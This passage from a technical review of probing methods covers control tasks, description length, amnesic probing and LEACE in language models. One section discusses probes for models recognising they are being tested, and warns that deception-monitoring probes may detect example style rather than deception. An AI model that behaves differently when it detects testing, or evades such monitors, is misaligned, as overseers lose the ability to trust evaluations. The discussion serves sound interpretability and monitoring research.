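| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

In part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises real accuracy by 0.1 points but accuracy on random labels by 21.6 points, so there is little reason to use one. Even the linear probe memorised enough to predict the random labels of 71% of words, probably because a few common words make up a large share of any English text. In predicting grammatical links, a hidden layer raises real accuracy by 3.3 points, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that some information about syntax trees is not available to a bilinear probe.

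Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity of the one-layer probe on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Using less training data or penalizing large weights also raised selectivity on this task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, but it did not raise selectivity.

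The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The one-layer probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", but it often labelled a singular name such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that this probe combined two clues, the final "s" and signs that the word is a name, to draw a distinction that the network itself may not make.

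### When two layers change places

Earlier studies had found that probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Selectivity reverses the order.

| Activations | Linear probe | Control | Selectivity | One hidden layer | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM over ELMo's input vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
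| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer has an advantage because it is closer to the input, where words are easier to identify, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. A probe on the second layer can rely much less on recognising words, so it must be using something that training produced, even though its accuracy is no better than that of a probe on an untrained LSTM.

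The reversal weakens the case for layer 1 without proving that layer 2 is better. Selectivity is higher at layer 2 because accuracy on random labels is 6 points lower there, while accuracy on real labels is 0.6 points lower. A layer that discarded some information about word identity could gain selectivity without encoding parts of speech better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property, which is more than these results support. The reversal also doesn't hold for grammatical links, where the bilinear probe's selectivity was 6.7 at layer 1 and 6.2 at layer 2.

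### Controls for sentences and positions

Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words, but it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A word like "dog" occurs many times, so a probe can learn its random label in training and recall it in the test. Whole sentences rarely repeat, so if each had its own random label, no probe could do better than chance on new sentences, and selectivity would just be accuracy above chance.

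A control for sentences therefore has to target a particular shortcut, such as length or the presence of certain words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for positions in a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from that reasoning will help when researchers copy it into another run of the model. States from early positions help more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

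### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. Their argument has four steps:

1. What activations R encode about a property T is their mutual information, I(T; R).
2. A network computes its activations from the sentence S, and processing cannot add information, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
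3. BERT gives different vectors to different sentences. The vectors therefore determine the sentence, and together they hold everything it reveals about its syntax.
4. A probe's average cross-entropy can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once R is known. The uncertainty about T minus the cross-entropy is therefore at most I(T; R), and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the closest estimate.

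Suppose a property has two equally common values, so its uncertainty is one bit. If a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits, the activations contain at least 0.5 bits of information about the property. If a larger probe reaches 0.2 bits on new data, they contain at least 0.8 bits. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the probe found the information or learned the task, because a probe can only learn to predict the property from the activations if they contain information about it.

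The third step is plausible if we ignore rounding. There are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are very unlikely to share a vector. But the same reasoning applies to an untrained network. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe therefore yields "insights about language and not about the actual representations".

They also criticised control tasks. These give each word a single random label, so "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, and the ideal solution is a look-up table. They saw no reason to penalise a probe for memorising words, because that is part of knowing a language. As for the mislabelled names, they replied that a more accurate probe misrepresents the network less often overall.

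Their own control changes the activations instead of the labels, replacing each BERT vector with one that depends only on the word, such as a fastText vector, which is built from pieces of the word's spelling. The information gain is I(T; R) minus the information the replacement gives about T. They estimated it in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. For parts of speech, multilingual BERT gave more information than fastText in only five languages, by at most 8.8% of the total uncertainty. For types of grammatical link, which depend more on context, it gave more in all eleven, but by at most 12.2%.

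In Turkish, the estimated gain for parts of speech was −4.2%. The true gain can't be negative if BERT's vectors determine the word, because a probe could look up the word and use its fastText vector. The estimate can be negative because real probes have to learn to do this from limited data.

### Ease of extraction

The main reply to the objection is that what matters is how easily a probe can extract information, and the negative gains support this. Total information does not distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, or BERT's vectors from the text itself, so it can't explain why networks are useful. Alain and Bengio had already made this point about image classifiers. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge the point and recommend that future work define ease of extraction more precisely.

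The right probe therefore depends on the question. A researcher checking whether activations contain any trace of a property, for instance to confirm that private data are gone, should use the strongest probe available. One asking whether the next layer could easily use the property has more reason to choose a linear probe, because that layer begins with a linear step. According to Belinkov, another paper by Pimentel and co-authors from the same year proposes a compromise, which is to report accuracy over a range of probe complexities instead of choosing one.

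### Two controls that nearly coincide

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between what the activations encode and what the probe learns. They wrote the probe's cross-entropy as

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL,

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property and KL measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. A low value can result from informative activations or from a probe that fits them well, so comparing cross-entropies alone can mislead.

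Subtracting a control should cancel much of the KL term if the probe fits both tasks about equally well. Zhu and Rudzicz derived the error that remains with random labels and with altered activations, measuring both in cross-entropy. If the randomisation is perfect, the two errors differ only by terms that don't depend on the activations, which largely removes the dispute over which control to use.

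Their experiment supports this less strongly than they suggest. They scored more than 10,000 probe settings by both criteria and reported that the criteria "highly agree", but the Spearman correlations were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. The correlations between accuracy and cross-entropy within each control were similarly weak, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18. The two criteria could easily lead researchers to choose different probes.

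The derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's task they aren't, because the label depends on the word and the activations identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection. Its probe, a learned prompt that makes the language model itself give the label, scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The ELMo results above also show that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, since a linear probe's accuracy on random labels ranged from 65.2% to 75.7% depending on the layer.

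### Counting the bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure of how easily a probe can extract a property. Suppose Alice has a set of activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels. If the activations make the labels predictable, she can send fewer bits, because a label that has probability p under a model they share takes −log₂ p bits to send.

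Bob also needs the model, and in the online code he gets it by training the same probe as Alice:

1. Alice sends a first small block of t₁ labels without a probe. With K possible labels, this costs t₁ log₂ K bits.
2. Both train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block, and Bob uses them to decode it.
4. They retrain on the longer list and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

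The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activations),

where the sum covers every label after the first block and p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks.

Encoding 1,000 labels with two equally common values takes 1,000 bits without the activations, or one bit per label. The table compares two imaginary networks, A and B, under the simplifying assumption that the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

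| Labels | Probability, A | Bits, A | Probability, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Next 400 | 0.8 | 129 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Last 500 | 0.9 | 76 | 0.9 | 76 |
| Total | | 305 | | 576 |

A's activations save 695 bits and B's save 424. The final probes are equally good, so the networks would score the same on a single test at the end. A's description length is shorter because its probe learned the pattern from 100 examples, instead of the 500 that B's probe needed. If the activations were unrelated to the labels, a probe could do no better than give a probability of 0.5 every time, which would save no bits.

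Voita and Titov also used a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the labels. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send, so a simple probe adds little to the message. Neither code can save more bits on average than the mutual information between activations and labels. Description length is thus compatible with Pimentel and colleagues' mathematics, but it also accounts for the effort of finding the pattern.

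### Description length on real and random labels

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Accuracy is in per cent, and online code length is in thousands of bits. Encoding the labels without the activations would take more than 5 million bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Code, real | Code, random |
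|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At the input layer, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones. Each word has one fixed vector there, which is enough to recall the word's random label but not to decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb. The random labels still took 75% more bits to encode. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of ten probe settings at this layer, but the real labels had the shorter description length in all ten.

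The variational code also removes unnecessary units from the probe. At layer 1, the probe for real labels kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, and the probe for random labels kept 272 and 260. Hewitt and Liang had looked for a suitable probe size by trial and error.

For parts of speech, layer 1 does better than layer 2 on description length and accuracy, but worse on selectivity. The rankings can differ because making words harder to identify raises a layer's selectivity but doesn't reduce the description length of the real labels.

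Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained input vectors but had random weights above them. The table shows first-layer results on five edge-probing tasks, with online code lengths in thousands of bits.

| Task | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, trained | Code, input | Code, untrained | Code, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
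| Phrase type | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Grammatical link | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Semantic role | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |

For parts of speech, probes on the trained network and on a random network differ in accuracy by two points, but the trained network's code is 35% shorter. The random network, which mixes nearby words with random weights, achieves 62% of the trained network's reduction in code length relative to the input vectors on this task, but only 12% on phrase types. On coreference, its code is longer than the input vectors' code.

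Researchers still use the method, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). The number of bits it gives depends on the design of the probe and the amount of data.

### Whether a linear probe shows a linear representation

Linear probes can memorise less than larger probes, but their success is easy to overinterpret. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) distinguishes two ways a linear probe can succeed. The network may arrange its activations mainly along the properties of interest, or it may compute many varied non-linear features, with some weighted sum of them happening to match the property. With enough random features, a linear probe can approximate almost any smooth function of the input.

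One proposal is to reverse the probe and use the properties to predict the activations. Suppose a layer has 100 unrelated activations of equal variance, and one of them records an object's position exactly. A linear probe would recover the position perfectly, but predicting the activations from the position would explain only 1% of their variance.

In a simulation with two underlying numbers, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. The two numbers explained about 20% of the variance in an untrained network of 1,024 units, 78% after training, and 99% after training with a penalty on large weights. The probe scored perfectly on both trained versions.

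Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, a pretrained image model, on artificial scenes with four people and two animals. A linear probe on DINOv3 explained 88% of the variance in their positions. On an untrained copy it explained 33%, which rose to 66% when the probe was better tuned. When the researchers instead predicted activations from positions, the positions explained 18% of the variance in DINOv3's activations and 2% in the untrained copy's. When they trained a probe on one drawing style and tested it on another, its correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy. Pretraining therefore added to what a rich set of random features provides, but positions accounted for only a small part of the representation.

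That standard is very strict. A general image model has to represent much more than the positions of six figures, so each property can have a clear direction and still explain little of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues accept that a low score rules out only a representation dominated by the chosen properties. The result still matters to anyone who assumes a probe's direction is one of the main axes along which a model organises its inputs.

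### When a failed probe means anything

A probe can fail because the property is absent, because the property is in a form the probe can't detect, or because the test is too small. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, give an example of a probe that failed because of the property's form. They used a method that removes linear information to erase gender bias from BERT's word vectors. A linear probe's accuracy in classifying words as stereotypically male or female then fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, which is about chance. But words with a similar bias remained close together. The correlation between a word's original bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.638 to 0.601. This measure doesn't use a trained classifier, and it indicates that gender bias remained in a form the linear probe couldn't detect.

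Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, worked out when a test is too small. They consider probes for attributes such as gender when only a share α of the texts contains any sign of the attribute. The marked texts form two clusters a distance s apart, measured in units of their spread, and the neutral texts lie halfway between them. The highest possible AUROC is then

α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

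where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms cover pairs in which both texts are marked, one is marked or neither is. If 30% of texts are marked and the clusters are completely separate, the result is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245, or about 0.76. A model could therefore separate the attribute perfectly and still give an unimpressive score. Under these assumptions no non-linear probe can do better, because the neutral texts contain nothing to find.

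For weakly separated clusters, the number of test texts needed to detect the attribute is roughly

n ≈ (2.05(z₁ + z₂)/(sα))²,

where z₁ and z₂ are set by the accepted rates of false alarms and misses. With 5% false alarms and 20% misses, their sum is about 2.49. If s = 1 and 10% of texts are marked, the test needs about 2,600 texts. With fewer, a score near 0.5 says little about the model, and Hai and Li recommend reporting such a test as underpowered rather than the model as unbiased.

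The short formula can underestimate the number of texts needed. In the six language models Hai and Li tested, s was at least 8.3, a level at which further separation hardly raises the score. For s = 10 and α = 0.1, the short formula gives 26 texts, while the full expression gives about 230. Hai and Li also found that cross-validation makes scores vary more by chance. They allow for 40% more spread, which roughly doubles the number of texts needed.

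### Directions that depend on the prompt

The wording of a probe's examples can matter more than the model it is meant to measure. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined probes for evaluation awareness, a model's apparent recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually build such a probe by subtracting the average activations for prompts that resemble ordinary use from the average for prompts that announce a test. They then score each model by how well the resulting direction separates other test prompts from ordinary ones.

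Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and put the same task text into all 36 combinations. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending only on the wording. It was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. Four models is a small sample, but the wording also changed the correlation's sign in two other model families. Noël's range includes the results of two earlier studies that had disagreed about the sign.

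Directions built from different tasks with the same wording were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different wordings, the similarity was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Adding more tasks would therefore not make comparisons between models reliable. Noël estimates that, under favourable assumptions, a fair comparison needs about nine combinations of wording, while current studies use one.

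A classifier that only counted words separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993, because the test prompts were multiple-choice questions and the ordinary ones were user requests. Noël adapted the control task by randomly swapping the labels within each pair of examples used to build the direction. The resulting directions carried no information about testing, but reached 70% to 116% of one study's published scores. These findings concern how test recognition was measured and don't show that models fail to recognise tests.

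A probe that monitors a deployed language model, for example for signs of deception, may also learn the style of the examples its developers collected or wrote to train it, instead of the property it is meant to detect. High accuracy on similar examples would not reveal this, so the developers would need to test the probe on new wordings and run a control with shuffled labels. The absence of alarms is also weak evidence that the behaviour is absent if the behaviour is rare and the developers have tested the probe on only a few genuine cases.

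## Whether the network uses the information a probe finds

A network's activations encode a property if a probe can read it from them, and the network uses the property if changing it in the activations changes the output. Selectivity and description length help to show that the activations encode a property, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov describes this as a main limitation of probing, since researchers train the probe separately from the network and for a different task.

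### A network that ignores one of its activations

Suppose a network represents each sentence by two activations, (a, b). The value of a is 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and b records the same for the object. The network's output, a score for the plural form of the verb, equals a. A probe that reads b identifies the object's number in every sentence. But if a researcher replaces b with 0, the output stays the same, so the network encodes the object's number without using it.

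Now suppose that subject and object have the same number in 75% of sentences, with singular and plural equally common. A probe that received only a could then predict object number with 75% accuracy. The correlation can also mislead a researcher whose probe receives both a and b. One simple linear probe, like a pattern CAV, uses the difference between the group averages as its direction. The average is (0.5, 1) for plural objects and (−0.5, −1) for singular ones, so the direction is w = (1, 2). The probe predicts a plural object when a + 2b is positive, and its predictions are always correct.

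To erase what this probe reads, the researcher subtracts the part of the activations that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

If subject and object are both plural, h is (1, 1), so h′ = (1, 1) − (3/5)(1, 2) = (0.4, −0.2). The output drops from 1 to 0.4 because the probe's direction includes some of a. The drop could be mistaken for evidence that the network uses object number.

### Training a network on sentences in one tense

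In a real network, researchers don't know in advance which properties affect the output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, therefore built training sets for natural language inference in which a chosen property could not help. For one set, they selected 69,652 of the full dataset's 392,702 sentence pairs. Both main verbs in each selected pair were in the past tense, so tense could not help to distinguish entailment from contradiction. They made similar sets with only singular subjects or only singular objects.

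For comparison, they trained the same encoders on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then probed all the encoders with the tense and number tasks of Conneau and colleagues. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent, with chance at 50. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for training with the property held constant.

| Encoder and initial word vectors | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
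|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-last, pretrained | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |
| BiLSTM-max, pretrained | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| BiLSTM-last, random | 63.9 / 62.9 | 69.1 / 68.8 | 63.9 / 62.0 |
| BiLSTM-max, random | 61.1 / 61.5 | 70.3 / 70.6 | 64.7 / 64.3 |

Making the property useless for the task lowered probe accuracy by less than three points, and sometimes raised it slightly. Starting from random rather than pretrained word vectors lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Much of the information the probes found therefore came from the pretrained vectors. The training sets were not perfectly uniform, because the rules used to select sentences agreed with the standard probing labels only 88% to 89% of the time.

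Information can persist in this way because training changes weights only when they affect the loss. In the two-number network, the loss doesn't depend on b, so its gradient with respect to b is zero, and training doesn't change weights that affect only b. Ravichander and colleagues also found irrelevant information in a network trained on an artificial task, which was to tell whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, and a probe could detect it well above chance although it had nothing to do with the answer. The probe's accuracy was lower for smaller encoders, which suggests that irrelevant information persists more easily when a network has more capacity than it needs.

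### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing a property from BERT's activations and measuring how well the model still predicted words. The method works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that this probe can no longer read anything from them.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations and project again.
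4. Stop when a new probe scores no more than one point above always choosing the most common label.
5. Pass the projected activations to the rest of the network and compare its word predictions with the original ones.

Steps 1 to 4 are called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. For a probe with a single weight vector, one projection is the formula above. If the probe has a row of weights for each label, the projection is

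h′ = (I − W⁺W)h,

where W contains the rows, I is the identity matrix and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. The result satisfies Wh′ = 0, so the probe gives every input the same scores.

Any large change to the activations may harm word prediction, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. The table shows their results for BERT-base's last layer, in per cent. The input included the words BERT had to predict, and the model's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

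| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entity type | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

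The phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a probe can read but the output doesn't need. Probes predicted them with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always choosing the more common label, yet removing them from the last layer did not harm word prediction. Removing them from some of the middle layers did lower accuracy when BERT had to predict hidden words.

Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removing a property (absolute Spearman correlation of about 0.09, p = 0.87). However, with only six properties, the correlation would need to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The order of the properties by damage also exactly matches their order by number of directions removed. The result for grammatical links is particularly weak, since removing random directions was nearly as harmful.

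To check that the damage came from losing the property itself, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for every property except grammatical links. But this recovery doesn't prove that the original model used the property. The two-number network never used b, and the projection turns its first activation into 0.8a − 0.4b. If the researcher supplies b again, a new output layer can add 0.4b and divide by 0.8 to recover a exactly.

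The effects on individual words are more informative. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Among 12,700 hidden determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. One would expect such mistakes from a model that had lost this information.

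### Damage to correlated information

The most common objection to amnesic probing is that it removes too much information. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that even in a setup designed to favour the chosen concept, the probe gave some weight to other features. Repeated projection can make this worse, because each new probe may find a direction that is less related to the concept.

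Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated projections with a single calculation. They proved that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess exactly when the average activations are the same for every label. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a predictor's average loss for a label can't be lower than the loss of its average prediction for that label. A linear predictor's average prediction depends only on the average activations, so if these are the same for every label, the predictor can't beat a constant guess.

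LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations:

r(h) = h − V⁺QV(h − μ).

Here μ is the average activation, and V rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction. Q keeps only the rescaled directions that correlate with the labels, and V⁺ reverses the rescaling. In the two-number network, this gives (a − 0.5b, 0). The average squared change is 1.25, compared with 1.4 for the projection along w.

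LEACE removed part-of-speech information from BERT's activations by removing 17 dimensions. INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a probe could still predict part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common label. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) then repeated three of the amnesic probing experiments with less destructive methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average of all other activations to the average for that label. The table gives BERT's word prediction accuracy, in per cent.

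| Removal | Grammatical link | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| As many random directions as LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, whereas with LEACE, targeted removal did more damage for all three. The estimated effect of grammatical links fell from 85 points to 7, so most of the original damage probably had little to do with those links. These results come from single runs, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report similar results when they repeated some of them.

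The choice of method also affects which layers seem important. Belrose and colleagues found that removing part-of-speech information with LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its greatest effect at layer 11, while INLP had its greatest effect at layer 6. When they applied LEACE to every layer of the largest LLaMA model they tested, which has 30 billion weights, its prediction loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.62. A less precise method raised the loss to 3.16, which would have exaggerated the role of parts of speech.

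### What remains after erasure

LEACE makes the smallest edit that hides a property, but when properties are correlated, that edit can change something else that the network uses. In the two-number network, the output for (1, 1) still drops from 1 to 0.5, although the network ignores b. Because a predicts b, LEACE has to remove part of a to make b linearly unpredictable.

The erased activations may also still encode object number non-linearly. After LEACE, the first activation is 0.5 or −1.5 for a plural object and −0.5 or 1.5 for a singular one. The averages are equal, but a multi-layer probe could recover object number perfectly. Even a linear rule that predicts a plural object whenever this activation is positive is right 75% of the time. This is possible because LEACE's guarantee covers convex losses, not accuracy or ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about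 AUROC.

Elazar and colleagues found signs that removing a property from a BERT layer can leave traces of it. When they removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had apparently turned the remaining information back into a form that a linear probe could read. So a small change in the output after removing a property is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it, unless linear probes also fail to find the property in later layers.

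### Activations that no sentence produces

Edited activations may also be unlike any the network normally produces. In the two-number network, both activations are always 1 or −1, so no sentence gives (0.4, −0.2). That network's output is linear, so its response to these activations is easy to predict, but a network with non-linear layers may behave in a way it never does with ordinary inputs.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed a small example with two classes, A and B. One unit in the next layer computes

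ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

This unit is 0 for every natural input of either class. To turn the class-B activations (0, 0, 1, 0) into class A, they added the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which sets the unit to 0.5. The network then outputs "A", but only because this unit is active. The experiment appears to confirm that the direction controls the class, even though the network doesn't use this unit to classify natural inputs.

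Such departures can be harmless, for example when the unnatural part of the change doesn't affect the next layer. Researchers can also compare edited activations with natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did so for a Gemma 3 model's statements about its own confidence and found cosine similarities above 0.99 between the edited activations and the originals. Replacing the activations at one token recovered 24.3% of the model's confidence, while a similar replacement at the next token recovered none. Both edits moved the activations about equally far from the originals, so general disruption can't explain the difference.

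### Measuring the quality of an intervention

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well different methods change one property while leaving another alone. They hid the verb in sentences such as "The boy with the keys … the door" and tried to change the subject's grammatical number in BERT's activations without affecting the number of the noun just before the verb. They checked the result with separate probes trained on data in which the two numbers were independent.

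Completeness measures how closely a checking probe's prediction matches the intended result, from 0 to 1. The probe should predict plural with certainty if the aim is to turn singular into plural, and give each option a probability of 0.5 if the aim is to remove information about number. Preservation measures how little the prediction for the other noun changes. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so a method that does nothing gets no credit for preserving everything. The table shows each method at its most reliable setting in the last layer.

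| Method | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (removal) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (removal) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (change to the other value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (change, using a non-linear probe) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same linear probes as INLP, but it moves activations across the probes' decision boundaries instead of projecting them onto those boundaries. In most settings, it made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time, compared with an original accuracy of 98.6%. In layers 1 to 9, methods based on non-linear probes were more reliable than AlterRep.

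Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scores badly because it has no natural equivalent. A writer can change "boy" to "boys", but can't replace it with an English noun that has no number. The probes used to check the removal had not been trained on activations without number, so their predictions for these may not mean much. This makes it hard to tell whether the removal or the measurement failed. The study didn't test LEACE.

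Newer work often combines probing with intervention. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied how models keep track of which objects are in which boxes. Probes found information about the boxes' contents in several places. Removing this information changed the model's answers as expected in only one case, when the information was a signal at an object's own token that the object had been taken out.

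Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examined arithmetic in three language models. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit may succeed by reading the 21. The researchers' probes could read a concept in 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept. They then tested whether the activations formed a recognisable shape, whether the shape remained after they removed related concepts, and whether changing it affected the answer. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases they could test for related concepts passed every test. Kumar and colleagues consider this count conservative because each case had to meet several strict thresholds. Changing shapes that came from a related concept affected the answer about as often as changing the others, so an effect on the answer does not show which concept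 is responsible.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Researchers can read a property from a network, measure the output's sensitivity to it (as TCAV does), remove it or change it. These methods answer different questions. The table shows all four applied to object number in the two-number network, for a sentence whose subject and object are both plural. The direction (1, 2) comes from the sentences in which subject and object number are correlated, and (0, 1) comes from sentences in which they are independent.

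| Evidence | What it can establish | Result with (1, 2) | Result with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A probe can recover the property | 100% accuracy | 100% accuracy |
| Sensitivity | A small step along the direction changes the output | rate of change 0.45 | rate of change 0 |
| Removal | The output depends on something in the removed directions | output falls from 1 to 0.4 | output stays at 1 |
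| Change to the opposite value | The output follows the direction when its value is reversed | output falls from 1 to −0.2 | output stays at 1 |

Removing information tests whether the output depends on it, but the network may have another copy. Changing a property to another value allows a more specific prediction, such as that a model will switch from "locks" to "lock". Giulianelli and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind by slightly changing an LSTM's hidden state.

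With the direction (1, 2), however, all three interventions wrongly suggest that the network uses object number. Reversing the value changes the preferred verb form. Training the probe on balanced sentences corrects the error in this example, but in a real network, researchers can balance only the properties they have thought of and can label.
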